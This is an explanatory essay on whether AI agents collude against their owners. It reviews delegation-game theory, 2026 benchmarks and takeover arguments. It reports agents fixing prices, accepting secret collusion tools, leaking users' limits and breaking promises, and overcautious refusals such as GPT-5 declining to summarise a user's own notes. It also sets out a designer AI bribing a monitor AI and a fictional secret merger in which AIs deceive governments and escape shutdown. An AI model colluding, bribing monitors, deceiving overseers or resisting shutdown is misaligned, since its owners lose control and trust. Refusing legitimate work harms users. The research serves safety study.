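Once A and B have their own preferences, making them better at working together may or may not be good for their owners. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, study this with a model in which each principal hands all its decisions to one agent, and the agents' actions determine the outcomes for the principals.

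The model separates control, which concerns an agent and its own principal, from cooperation among the agents. Each depends partly on alignment and partly on capability:

| | Alignment | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| Control | How closely the agent's preferences match its principal's | How well the agent satisfies its own preferences, given what the others do |
| Cooperation | How similar the agents' preferences are to each other | How much the agents gain together by avoiding the costs of selfish choices |

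The four measures generally run from 0 to 1. An agent with exactly its principal's preferences has a control alignment of 1, and an agent with the opposite preferences has 0. The measures can vary independently, so two agents can be excellent at cooperating even if neither shares its principal's preferences.

In an example from the paper, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway and a beach road. A car scores 6 if it has the motorway to itself and 3 if both cars take it. The beach road scores 2 for a car alone and 0 if both take it. If each car maximizes its own score, both take the motorway and score 3. If they cooperate by taking turns on the motorway, they average 4.

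Suppose there are also two passengers, with invented preferences. They are going to the same wedding, and each values travelling in convoy at 5 and travelling separately at 1. The selfish cars both take the motorway, so each passenger gets 5. The cooperative cars take different roads, which makes both cars better off but leaves each passenger with only 1.

The main theorem puts a ceiling on how much the principals can lose compared with their best possible average payoff:

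$$\hat{w}_\star - \hat{w} \le \frac{4K}{n}\sum_i \hat{m}_i(1 - IA_i) + r^*\big[(w_0 - w_\epsilon) + (1 - CC)(w_\star - w_0)\big] + R$$

Here $\hat{w}$ is the principals' average payoff and $\hat{w}_\star$ is the best they could get. $IA_i$ is agent $i$'s alignment with its principal, $n$ is the number of principals, $\hat{m}_i$ reflects how much is at stake for each principal, and $K$ is a constant. The first term measures poor alignment.

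The bracket measures what the agents lose by their own standards. $w_\star$ is their best average payoff, and $w_0$ is the worst they can end up with if each responds perfectly to the others. $w_\epsilon$ is the same worst case when the agents make mistakes. $CC$ is their ability to cooperate, which equals 1 if the cars reach their average of 4. The factor $r^*$ converts the agents' units into the principals', and $R$ is a remainder that is zero if the conversion rate is the same for every pair.

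Better cooperation raises $CC$ and shrinks the bracketed expression, but leaves the first term unchanged. If A and B have goals their owners don't share, the owners could still lose a lot however well the two systems work together. The theorem gives only an upper limit on that loss, so it doesn't prove that the owners will lose that much, but the passenger example shows that they can.

Good control doesn't guarantee a good outcome either. If the passengers' preferences had matched their cars' exactly, selfish cars would have got them 3 each when they could have averaged 4. Sourbut and colleagues prove that, even with perfect control, the loss can be almost as large as the whole range of possible outcomes.

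Even perfectly loyal and cooperative agents may not maximize the principals' average payoff. They reach a Pareto-optimal outcome, but it may favor one principal heavily if that principal's agent scores outcomes on a larger scale. Owners face a similar problem in a value handshake, because a loyal but weak system would get its owner only a small weight in the merged system's goals.

To test the theory, Sourbut and colleagues generated 25 random games at each setting, with about ten possible outcomes per game. They varied one measure at a time and kept the others at 0.9. The principals' average payoff rose with every measure, and alignment mattered more than capability, probably because agents can coordinate easily in such small games. The pattern held in games with up to 1,000 outcomes, although the theorem's limits became less precise. These results are averages over random games, so cases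 like the convoy may not show up in them.

A second experiment tested how well the measures could be estimated from samples of play. Alignment was much easier to estimate than capability. An owner has to see A and B work both together and apart to learn how well they cooperate and what each would do alone.

The model leaves out the owners' main defence, which is to correct an agent or revoke a deal. Its principals can't act once they have delegated.

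### What makes a side deal hold

Economists have studied how a principal can stop its agents from making deals with each other. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986), Jean Tirole modelled an owner, a worker and a supervisor. The supervisor sometimes finds evidence that the job is easier than the owner thinks, and the worker might pay the supervisor to hide it.

Suppose an owner gives its AI agent, A, 100 hours of computing time for a job that needs only 60. A wants the spare 40 hours for a project of its own, but a monitoring system, M, knows how much the job needs. A can offer M some of the spare time to stay silent. If half of any time transferred in secret is lost, M can receive at most 20 hours. The owner can therefore offer M 21 hours to report the truth. M accepts, and the owner recovers 40 hours in exchange for the 21 it gives M.

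If A and M can transfer time without waste, A can offer M up to 40 hours, and to outbid A the owner would have to give M more time than the owner recovers. An AI merger would put A and M in this position, because once they share a goal, it makes no difference to them which one holds the time. M would then report the truth only for a reward of more than 40 hours. The owner could also give A a smaller budget, so that A has less time to hide, but some difficult jobs would then fail.

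Either side could also cheat on the side deal. If A pays first, M can take the payment and report A anyway. If M stays silent first, A can refuse to pay. No court would enforce the deal, so A and M need another way to enforce it, such as the prospect of future deals. Tirole's model assumes that they have one.

Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort made a similar assumption in *Collusion Under Asymmetric Information* (1997), but their agents don't know each other's costs. Each may misstate its own costs to get a better share of the side deal, which makes collusion harder. An owner can design rewards that exploit this distrust.

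AI systems that could read each other's code might lose that distrust and be able to check in advance that the other would keep its word. This would make an owner's rewards less effective and a value handshake more practical. An owner could respond by keeping its agents from inspecting each other or by limiting how often they meet.

Rewards also work only if M wants what the owner offers and expects to receive it. An owner can promise M 21 hours, but M can't sue if the owner changes its mind.

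### Should AI systems own property?

Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, want to make such promises enforceable. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), they argue that advanced AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for some harms, which current law does not allow. They mainly worry that a commitment problem like Fearon's could lead to war between humans and AI systems with different goals. In their view, trade gives both sides a continuing reason not to attack.

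An AI might, for example, earn 5 units a year from lawful trade and value each year's earnings 10 percent less than the previous year's, so that trading forever would be worth 50 units. It could instead try to seize 100 units, with a 40 percent chance of success and nothing if it failed. The attempt would be worth 40 units, so the AI would prefer to trade. If it had no right to trade and so earned nothing, it would lose nothing by attacking.

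The AI researcher Matthew Barnett has argued more broadly since 2024 that AI systems don't have to share human values to live peacefully with people, since human strangers trade without sharing each other's values. In his view, AI systems could earn wages and buy what they want, while people lived on their capital and government welfare. Taking over the world would be risky and wasteful by comparison. AI systems would also have their own reasons to oppose taking property from the old and weak, because they would become obsolete as better systems appeared.

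Critics reply that trade protects people only while they have something to offer or can defend themselves. If the AI in the example became strong enough to have a 60 percent chance of success, attacking would be worth 60, while trade would still be worth 50. Some also doubt that an AI would hold back to preserve a norm when its own restraint makes little difference to whether the norm survives. Barnett answers that laws can deal with individual thieves, and that mass expropriation would need many AI systems to agree.

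A value handshake makes that agreement easier to imagine. Barnett's argument from obsolescence depends on AI systems expecting to become obsolete and weak. But obsolescence matters less to a system that has merged, because its goal keeps its weight when better hardware replaces the old. Dai's objection to Hanson also applies, since systems that can merge may not need the laws that protect people's savings.

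Property rights would also give AI systems much of what the ladder shows they need for a value handshake. If A owned its data centre, it could pledge the centre to B, and the company that built A could no longer take the centre back. The merger might at least happen in the open, where courts and regulators could examine it. Supporters could add that systems with a lawful way to get what they want have less reason to make secret deals.

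A more cautious proposal is to pay AI systems without giving them full control of the money. A company could put money or computing time in a trust for A, and the trustee would release it only after checking that A had been honest. A would then have something to lose from a side deal, but couldn't pledge it to B. This might work for a system with modest aims, but it would probably fail with A in the earlier example, which stands to gain a tenth of all resources from merging, far more than a company could put in a trust.

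## Do present AI agents make deals their owners did not authorise?

In tests, AI agents often make deals their owners did not authorise, though mostly for reasons that have little to do with a value handshake. Suppose A and B are still negotiating over their companies' data centres, and A's owner wants at least half of the computing time. A might accept 45 percent because it lost track of that limit. It might agree with B to charge customers the same price because its owner told it to make money. Or it might accept 45 percent in return for nights without monitoring, to use for a project of its own. A's owner authorised none of these deals, but only the last would show an AI system bargaining for itself.

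In 2026 several groups tested language-model agents for loyalty, collusion and the ability to keep a promise. Nearly everything they found looks like either error or overeager pursuit of the agent's intended goal.

### Agents that represent people badly

In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) tested 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Each model negotiated for a simulated user over things like refunds, hospital bills and deposits. The benchmark, SovereignNegotiation-Bench, has 1,764 scenarios, which pair each of 252 situations with each of seven negotiating tactics. The user sets two figures. The agent may accept anything above the higher figure, must never go below the lower one, and has to ask before accepting anything in between. In 30 percent of situations, the user raises the lower figure partway through.

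A faithful success requires the agent to reach the right outcome, which is sometimes no deal, without breaching any of three duties from agency law. It must not agree to terms worse than the user's limit, act without a required approval, or reveal the user's secrets, including the limit itself.

The models managed this in 6 to 75 percent of the 1,435 scenarios in Liu's final test. A rule-based program managed it in 92 percent, so the task was possible, although Liu wrote that program knowing how the scenarios worked. The models reached 13,755 agreements, 48 percent of which breached at least one duty.

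Averaged over the models, agents revealed the user's limit in about a third of negotiations, skipped a required approval in about an eighth, and agreed to terms below the limit in about a twentieth. One model asked an internet company for a credit of $165, added that its client wouldn't settle for less than $145, and got $145. Similarly, if A told B in a value handshake that it would accept anything above 0.48, B could keep almost all of the 0.20 that the merger saves.

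Liu also tried a software check that blocks binding steps the user hasn't approved. On the one model tested, it stopped nearly all unauthorised agreements. It didn't prevent leaks, because it didn't read the agent's messages. The rate of faithful success didn't rise significantly. Owners can apparently stop an agent from making unauthorised deals more easily than they can stop it from leaking information.

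These results probably don't apply directly to the best commercial agents. Liu tested none of the leading commercial models, and turned off or reduced step-by-step reasoning in the tested models that offer it. The scripted opponent also exploited every leak it detected, which present AI negotiators often fail to do.

An agent can also fail its owner by refusing too much. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) tested 13 models, including several commercial ones, on tasks in which an AI counterparty flatters the agent, pressures it or invents a deadline. The main comparison used 36 of the benchmark's 75 tasks. Nine models failed their owners in less than 20 percent of trials, but GPT-5 failed in 71 percent and Qwen3.5-27B in 75 percent.

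Together, the three models with the highest failure rates failed to carry out a legitimate request in 67 percent of trials and leaked something in only 3 percent. In one case in the benchmark, for example, a principal asks for a summary of her own notes, which an overcautious agent may treat as secret. GPT-5's result therefore doesn't mean that it sided with the other party.

Li and Shi wrote seven loyalty rules for the agent's instructions. In a single run, the rules cut one model's failures from 25 to 12 percent, but made the overcautious models refuse even more. Li and Shi argue that there is a trade-off between leaking and refusing, which none of their methods avoided. They see a similar trade-off in Anthropic's models. Anthropic had trained Claude Opus 4.7 partly on business skills and on resisting hostile agents, and found that this training contributed to dishonesty. Without that training,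 Opus 4.8 was more honest but easier to scam and worse at negotiating.

The counterparties and judges in this study were AI models, and a skilled human negotiator might extract more from the agents. Still, both studies mainly show incompetence, because an agent that gives away its user's limit, or won't summarize her notes, gets nothing in return.

### Agents that don't keep their promises

Two systems that wanted to merge would also have to keep to what they had agreed. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) had pairs of agents share a stock of resources. Each agent had private projects, such as one that turned 3 wood and 2 stone into 50 points. The agents exchanged up to five messages each and then placed their orders separately. If their combined orders exceeded the supply of any resource, neither scored.

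Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash played 720 games of four rounds each, in every pairing. Working alone with full information, each model could find the best joint plan. When the agents' interests conflicted most, exchanging messages raised their joint score from 18 percent to 63 percent of the best possible. But in 17.1 percent of all rounds, at least one agent abandoned an agreement, according to an AI judge that the researchers had checked against human ratings of 40 rounds.

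Some agents proposed a split and then worked out their orders as if they had never proposed it. Others dropped the plan once they noticed an option that gave them more. The results don't fully distinguish agents that forgot the plan from agents that cheated.

In a further test with GPT-5 mini and Qwen, Yao and colleagues showed each agent the other's projects in advance. The share of rounds in which the agents misunderstood each other fell from 37.5 percent to 1 percent, but the share with an abandoned agreement fell only from 14.8 to 13.8 percent. Like Fearon's states, these agents had a commitment problem, though partly because they lost track of what they had promised.

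A contract can help if something enforces it. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) introduces CT-Bench, a board game in which a player pays a red chip to enter a red square and a blue chip to enter a blue one. One player starts with red chips and the other with blue, so they may need each other to reach the goal. They can promise to pay for each other's later moves, but they can break these promises. Six models each played against a copy of themselves. On average they failed to honor 32 percent of their promises, with rates from 1 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 percent for Qwen-3-30B. Some failures happened because a player had run out of chips.

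The researchers then let the players negotiate a contract before the game. In the most successful version, another AI model turned the agreed terms into code, both players approved it, and the game moved the chips automatically. A player that couldn't hand over the chips it owed scored zero. The average joint score rose from 77 to 89 percent of the maximum. On boards where each player needed the other, both reached the goal in 79 percent of games, up from 61 percent without a contract.

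Both players finished in only 46 percent of the games in which the contract stayed in ordinary language and an AI judge interpreted it at every move. The players seem to have relied too much on the contract and stopped making the extra trades they needed. A merger agreement would have to cover far more than a few coloured squares, so any problems with interpretation would probably be worse.

The enforced contracts raised the weaker player's score by 68 percent on boards where only the stronger player could finish alone. The stronger player's score didn't change significantly, so a stronger system in A's position would have no reason to accept such a deal.

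Wyse and colleagues acknowledge that the game is small and that pairs of identical models may not represent mixed ones. The players also had no owners who could cancel a contract halfway, and the game enforced the contracts, whereas rival companies or states would lack an enforcer. So CT-Bench shows that agents can write useful contracts when someone else makes them binding. It doesn't show agents making a deal against their owners' wishes, because the rules allowed every contract.

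### Agents that collude to do their job

In Vending-Bench, a simulation by the testing company Andon Labs, AI models run vending-machine businesses and try to end up with as much money as possible. Its Arena mode has several models compete at the same location. According to Inc., Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to its rivals there, which were Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The price of bottled water rose to $3. Opus 4.6 wrote, "My pricing coordination worked!", according to Futurism.

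Accounts differ on how many rivals joined. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* mentions one, while Claude World, an unofficial summary, says all three agreed.

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 still took part in price cartels, but less than earlier models. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that cartels became more common again with Claude Fable 5, which formed them in 9 of 12 runs of the company's internal business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which explains only part of the difference. Twelve runs per model are too few to estimate the rates precisely.

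In a July 2026 test, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines on a simulated street in San Francisco and emailed each other under pseudonyms, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). All three bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch report quoted by Reece (2026).

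Invented sales figures illustrate the incentive to undercut. If the three machines split 30 customers a day equally at $2.15, each makes 10 × $0.65 = $6.50. If Sol charges a cent less and every customer goes to the cheapest machine, Sol makes 30 × $0.64 = $19.20. Nothing enforced the agreed price, so the cartel ran into the commitment problem within moments.

Nobody reported telling these agents to fix prices, and a real owner might have faced an antitrust lawsuit over the agreement, even though Sol broke it. But both making the agreement and breaking it served the goal of making money. These agents colluded openly, but simpler pricing programs had already learned to collude without exchanging messages.

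*Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) tested how readily agents accept an offer to collude. Twelve models took part in two four-player games, a card game of bluffing and a game in which players gather apples and have to keep a river clean so that more will grow. The researchers offered an agent either a private channel to one other player or private strategic hints to share with that player. They described the tool as secret and unfair to the others, and the agent could refuse without penalty.

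Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools, the private channel and the hints, at least 98 percent of the time. The other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B, always refused. But when the offer no longer described the tool as unfair, Claude accepted the private channel every time and the hints 49 percent of the time, while Qwen accepted the channel 58 percent of the time and the hints 90 percent. An offer that raised ethical concerns cut acceptance among the larger models to between 0 and 16 percent.

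Agreeing to collude wasn't always enough to form an alliance. GPT-4.1 accepted every offer of hints, but it chose Claude as its partner 97 percent of the time. Claude turned it down, so only 3 percent of these alliances formed. Alliances that did form benefited the players. In the card game, players with a private channel mostly stopped challenging each other's bluffs, and their average score rose from about 10 to 32 points a game.

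The scores come from only four small models, and the researchers supplied the means of colluding. An agent might have thought that a tool from the game's designer was part of the game, but most models still accepted the offer when it didn't mention the designer. The colluding agents harmed the other players, not their owners, so the experiment shows agents taking an unfair advantage in a competition more clearly than it shows disloyalty.

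### Signs of bargaining for an agent's own ends

*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, October 2026) found that agents often keep colluding after the reward for it stops. This suggests that helping with an assigned goal is not always their only reason for colluding.

In this experiment, two agents each check a piece of computer code for bugs and then accept or reject each other's work. The rules let an agent accept only after it has seen its partner's complete log. The log never fits into the short messages the agents can send, so they always have to reject. But an agent earns 10 points when its verdict matches whether the work was correct, so accepting usually earns more. Cahyono counts it as collusion when both agents accept anyway.

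Cahyono waited until a pair had colluded twice, saved its history, and then continued from that point under different conditions. The three models produced 45 such histories and 1,325 runs in total. The table gives the share of later rounds in which both agents broke the rule:

| What changed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing; the reward continued | 83% | 100% | 100% |
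| The reward stopped, and the agents knew | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| The reward stopped, and a fresh agent replaced one of the pair | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The reward continued, and a fresh agent replaced one of the pair | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| The reward stopped, and both agents lost their memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pairs that never received a reward never colluded, so the reward started the collusion, but the agents' memory was enough to sustain it. When one agent was replaced and no reward was offered, the new agent always followed the rule, while the remaining agent still accepted unverified work in 56 to 99 percent of its verdicts, depending on the model.

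Cahyono thinks these agents had learned to believe that a summary was good enough evidence, rather than to value their arrangement for its own sake. Another part of the experiment supports this. When the message limit no longer applied and one agent's work was deliberately faulty, the other agents read the full logs and accepted only 2 of 135 faulty pieces. Agents trying to protect each other would probably have accepted more.

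An owner acting alone may not be able to end a side deal if the reward for it continues. Erasing both agents' memories stopped the collusion in every case, but rival owners can each reset only their own agent. With GPT-6-Luna, collusion formed again within five rounds in 15 of 30 runs after one agent was replaced, compared with 2 of 15 when both were fresh. Cahyono tested only one main type of task and chose pairs that had started colluding fairly quickly, so slower pairs might stop more easily.

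Zeng and Rudzicz also removed the instruction to maximize survival and points, and all eight open-weight models accepted the secret tools as often as before. This doesn't show that the agents had independent aims, because they could still read the rules and the scoring system and easily infer that they were supposed to win. GPT-4.1's acceptance of the hints fell from 100 to 14 percent, which suggests that it had accepted them largely because of the instruction. Claude's change of answer when the wording changed is also hard to reconcile with the stable aims that a value handshake requires.

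In the most serious real incident, in July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents cooperated without permission in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents all came from one developer, so the incident doesn't show rivals' systems making a deal.

None of these tests therefore clearly shows an agent sacrificing its owner's interests for a stable aim of its own, let alone two rivals' agents compromising over such aims. This is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem, because the researchers gave each agent its goal and mostly measured how well or how fairly the agent pursued it. They could easily have missed an aim that nobody had assigned. Many of the models were also small or no longer among the best.

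In a better test, researchers would offer an agent something that its owner doesn't want and that it could get only by doing worse at its assigned goal. They would then check whether the agent kept choosing it when they changed the wording, the task and the partner. If it did, they could have a rival's agent offer the same thing in return for a side deal.

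## Could AI systems merge without their owners' consent?

No one has yet observed AI agents with rival owners compromising over the agents' own aims, but several writers expect it once AI systems become much more capable than people. They think an owner's authority is an obstacle only while the owner can understand what its system is doing and stop it. Some critics doubt that AI systems would side with each other against their owners, and others think people would see the change coming and have time to respond.

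### Playing one AI against another

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), holds the strongest version of this view. MIRI's *AGI Ruin* is a revised version of his 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI. If twenty superintelligences with different goals shared the world with humanity, he would expect them to cooperate with each other and leave people out. He argues that people couldn't take part in the agreements because they can't reason reliably about the code of such systems. He also thinks sufficiently intelligent agents can probably behave as a single agent, even when their owners have set them against each other.

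Suppose an owner has one AI design microscopic machines and a second AI, with a different goal, check the designs for danger. The owner expects the checker to have no reason to protect the designer. But the designer could commit to giving half the universe to any checker that approves its designs, even without knowing what the checker wants. If the checker can verify the commitment, it gains more by approving a dangerous design than by reporting it. In Tirole's model, an owner could sometimes prevent this by offering the checker a reward larger than the bribe, but no owner could offer more than half the universe.

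The example requires the checker to understand the designer far better than anyone can understand a neural network today. It also assumes that both systems have goals their owner didn't intend, which makes them misaligned.

Dai's argument that a corrigible AI would make a poor merger partner gives little assurance against mergers without owners' consent, because Yudkowsky doubts that a very capable AI would stay corrigible. He writes that MIRI tried and failed to find a coherent formula for an agent that would let people shut it down but wouldn't try to make them do so. Training might produce the right behaviour in familiar situations, but he compares this to teaching a system that has learned arithmetic that 222 + 222 = 555, and expects the exception to break when the system meets new problems. MIRI's failure shows that the problem is hard, but doesn't show that it is impossible to solve.

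### Colonists and horses

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, thinks much less coordination would be enough. He imagines owners protesting, too late, that their AI systems had different designs, goals and users, and that the owners had even told them to compete. He points out that European powers fought each other constantly and still divided much of the world between them. A Native American who expected the laws that kept the peace among Europeans to protect the tribe too would have been disastrously wrong.

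On this view, AI systems could exclude people from their deals without merging or even ceasing to fight each other. Kokotajlo thinks that even if they coordinated only as well as humans do, they would more likely than not stage a coup once it had a high chance of success. Some AI systems might ally with people against another AI, but the winners would then have to choose their next target, and people would be contributing less and less to their side. He thinks developers might be able to train AI systems to coordinate badly, for example by rewarding them for betraying each other, but he doesn't expect this to happen by default.

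Hanson objected to a similar comparison between people and horses. He said that horses didn't build humans or bring them into a horse society where each human began by serving a particular horse. Kokotajlo answered with an invented island, Atlantis, whose people hire European workers and buy European technology but forbid themselves to understand it. After three centuries, Europeans outnumber the islanders 100 to 1 and run almost the whole economy. Kokotajlo finds it very implausible that the islanders would still be safely in charge.

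But the Europeans arrive in Atlantis with their own goals, whereas developers can shape an AI's goals before it starts work. Kokotajlo agrees that this is a huge advantage if developers succeed in aligning the AI or limit what it can do. He and Hanson therefore disagree more about how often training will fail, and whether the failures will be similar enough to unite the systems, than about history.

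### Loyalty and gradual change

In 2023, the writer Jonathan Paulson asked why AI systems should coordinate better with each other than with people. Similar training might give them similar aims, but humans are even more alike and still have trouble cooperating. An AI could run a copy of another system to see how it behaves, but containing the copy would be as hard for the AI as it is for human testers.

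Another commenter asked Paulson to imagine billions of digital copies of the mathematician John von Neumann deciding that they should be in charge. Paulson doubted they would decide anything collectively, since cooperating even with a near-copy of oneself isn't trivial. He expected most of them to end up working with some group of humans, probably the people who had made them or those they worked with most closely.

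The tests of present agents mostly fit this account, because the agents usually failed their owners through error rather than disloyalty. The attack on Hugging Face fits it less well, since hundreds of one developer's agents cooperated without permission. Paulson also accepted that people could lose control even if AI systems coordinated badly.

Barnett, who argues for trade between people and AI systems, agrees that some AI systems will eventually coordinate much better than humans, but he expects this ability to grow gradually. People would see AI systems acting together in growing groups, notice the harm before it became extreme, and hold back if it was too great. He thinks people will hand over control of the world when AI systems are only modestly better than humans at coordinating. A perfectly united coalition would become a problem later, when humans were no longer in charge.

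One reply was that gradual progress can still lead to systems that act as one agent. That's true, but Barnett's point is mainly that people would get a warning. The warning would help only if people noticed the coordination and were willing to slow down. Two systems might have reason to hide their coordination, and a government in an AI race might not be willing to slow down. Barnett's argument also barely addresses how people would fare after the handover, the period Hanson's case for law is meant to cover.

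### Would AI systems need law?

In *Prefer Law To Values*, Hanson compared choosing what robots to build with choosing a country to move to. Someone who had to emigrate would look for a country where they could prosper without fear of theft, not one whose people were weak or stupid or gave the same answers as them on a values survey. A retiree would care less about whether the locals valued their skills, but just as much about theft. Hanson therefore hoped that people could retire safely among far more capable robots that used the same law with people as with each other.

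He didn't claim that robots were harmless. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he recommended that people and robots live intermingled so that alliances would form between them. *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers* applies the same reasoning to uploads (digital copies of human minds) and says they should borrow and trade through the same institutions as everyone else. It points out that the rest of society could already agree to enslave or kill a small group such as retirees.

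In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022), Hanson called it quite implausible that all advanced AI systems would merge, as Yudkowsky had claimed. He expects many suppliers to sell systems of similar ability that would limit each other, as rival armies do, and he expects people to have their own AI advisers. He argues that a taxi firm would quickly notice and replace a scheduling AI that stopped sending cars to passengers. An AI that ran a whole firm and ignored its investors could do more damage, he says, but firms and armies already know how to guard against coups.

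A merger would remove the competition that Hanson relies on. Dai replied in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* that AI systems able to merge wouldn't need law among themselves, so trying to preserve human legal institutions into the AI era would probably be futile.

Suppose people own 2 percent of all wealth and a hundred AI systems own the rest. If the systems seized the people's share, but each then feared being next and together they spent 5 percent of all wealth on protection from each other, they would lose more than they gained. If all hundred had merged into one, it would have no other system to fear and almost all of the 2 percent would be gain. Dai's reply is therefore strongest if the merger is nearly complete. Two large blocs might still want a law to protect them from each other, but they could write one that didn't protect people.

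*Might law save us from uncaring AI* asks whether the factors that now stop a majority from crushing a minority would apply to any agents, or depend on human traits such as empathy and conformism, which AI systems may not share. According to the abstract of a University of Oxford lecture, *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene* (2024), law is valuable partly because people have limited memories, favour their friends and find it hard to coordinate in large numbers, so agents without these limits have less reason to value it.

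Hanson has also argued that a very powerful AI would have to manage enormous internal coordination problems. *I don't get it, seriously I do not understand*, a critical reply, answers that training can adjust every part of a neural network towards one objective, which no firm can do to its employees. That is true of a single network, but a merger made from many copies of two different models would be more like a firm.

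### A secret merger, step by step

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* is a fictional account of how AI systems might get past their owners. It can't show how likely this is, but it describes month by month how each obstacle fails, so readers can check whether it gives an argument for each failure or only assumes it.

In the scenario, the first obstacle to fail is the owners' knowledge of what their AIs are doing. Agent-4, whose American developers have begun to suspect it, lets Chinese hackers steal the copy that later combines with Deep-1 in secret. DeepCent, the Chinese company that owns Deep-1, does monitor it, but Deep-1 already handles the company's security, writes its training code and chooses its experiments. It isn't surprising that an AI with all these jobs can mislead its owner. But the scenario assumes that DeepCent would give one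 AI all of them, and that the leading AIs of two rival countries would both be misaligned. A loyal Deep-1 would presumably have reported Agent-4's offer.

The two AIs don't trust each other. The author says each would do best to cooperate until it could seize power alone, then turn on its partner. They stay together because neither is ever strong enough to do that. This is a reasonable argument for an alliance, but such an alliance is weaker than a value handshake because it could end as soon as one side pulled ahead.

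The owners then use their power to revoke, and nearly succeed. By the end of October 2027, the same month as the theft, the American president has ordered all running copies of Agent-4 shut down. DeepCent freezes its copies too, even though its experts lean towards trusting them. DeepCent doesn't know about the merger, but the freeze undoes half of it. Revocation fails only because Agent-4 has already escaped to computers elsewhere, which the scenario covers in a single sentence. The author openly treats this failure as an assumption. The scenario is meant to explore what would happen if Agent-4 resisted a shutdown that it accepts in *AI 2027*.

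The scenario gives more reasons for its next step. More than a dozen governments start using Agent-4 because they fear American dominance, have no comparable AI of their own, and have been told they can switch it off. But this step also assumes that nobody with a copy can change Agent-4's goals.

Law is barely an obstacle in the scenario. Two American AI companies merge very quickly, with no mention of antitrust review. The president then uses the Defense Production Act to move most of a third company's computing power to the merged company. *AI 2027* includes a similar order, which, according to a note, works because the companies' leaders cooperate instead of suing.

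### The price of peace

By late November, Agent-4 and Deep-2, the successor to Deep-1, estimate that they have only a 10 percent chance of taking over the world. A few weeks later they negotiate a deal that gives them three-quarters of space, while Elara-3, the loyal American AI, gets the remaining quarter for the United States and its allies. Deep-2 gets twice as much as Agent-4 because it has more computing power and the trust of the Chinese government.

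The White House's approval can make sense even though its side would probably win a war, because the deal leaves Elara-3 with Earth as well as a quarter of space. Suppose the White House values a safe Earth at 90 points and all of space at 10. Fighting, with a 90 percent chance of keeping everything, is worth 0.9 × 100 = 90 points. The deal is worth 90 for Earth plus 2.5 for a quarter of space, or 92.5. If the White House instead valued Earth and space at 50 each, the deal would be worth only 62.5, and fighting would still be worth 90.

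With these odds, the White House should accept only if Earth makes up at least 87 percent of what it cares about. The threshold would be lower if the White House also counted the people who would die in a war it won. So approval is plausible but far from certain. Kokotajlo comments that the United States might have kept racing and won everything, or there might have been a world war.

The American owner knows the real terms and agrees to them. But only the highest levels of government know, so if the arms-control treaty went to the Senate, senators would vote without having seen the division of space. The scenario doesn't discuss this. Beijing doesn't know the real terms either, because Deep-2 tells it only about arms control.

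The author gives three reasons why world leaders accept a treaty that will be used to betray them. They think it is narrower than it is, the AIs are intelligent enough to trick them easily, and they have few alternatives to war. The first reason mostly repeats that the leaders are deceived, and the second assumes a very large gap in ability between the AIs and the leaders. The third seems the strongest, because frightened governments have signed agreements they didn't fully trust.

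### Waiting for the new chips

Control of hardware is the longest-lasting obstacle. The AIs' enforcer, Consensus-1, has to run on most of the world's AI chips, and the deal calls for new chips that can't run anything else. The AIs estimate that making enough of them will take nearly a year. For the first few months, governments shut down about 90 percent of the world's AI computing power and cut the fast connections between the remaining chips so that nobody can train a new model. They also search for hidden data centres and biological weapons. Devices that confirm a server isn't training AI then replace the crudest restrictions, and the data centres gradually come back online.

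Until enough of the new chips are running, any government with its own chips could still back out. In the earlier example of a secret merger, there was a 2 percent chance each week that an owner would take everything back. Over fifty weeks, the same weekly risk would come to 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 percent. To keep the total below the 21 percent that A could tolerate, the weekly risk would have to be less than half a percent.

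In the scenario, some people want to pull out of the deal because the economy is in disarray, but AIs in every country advise them to stay. The author can equally imagine the deal collapsing and can't say which outcome is more likely, but chose the version in which it holds largely because it was easier to work through. The final failure of hardware control is therefore an assumption too.

One reader asked when control of resources would pass from companies to AI systems. Another answered that it would happen once an AI had enough loyal military power to stop anyone from taking the resources back. This test is more useful than legal ownership, and the AIs don't clearly pass it until Consensus-1 runs on most of the chips.

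### The two endings of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* has two endings, and both also include an AI called Consensus-1:

| | *AI 2027*, race ending | *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | The three-way deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The American AI | Misaligned | Loyal | Loyal |
| The Chinese AI | Misaligned | Misaligned | Misaligned |
| An AI without an owner | None | None | Agent-4 |
| Who knows the real terms | Neither government | The White House | The White House |
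| What Consensus-1 does | Pursues a compromise between the AIs' goals | Enforces a treaty | Enforces a treaty |
| What people get | Nothing; it kills almost everyone | Earth and most of space, under American leadership | Earth and a quarter of space, under American leadership |

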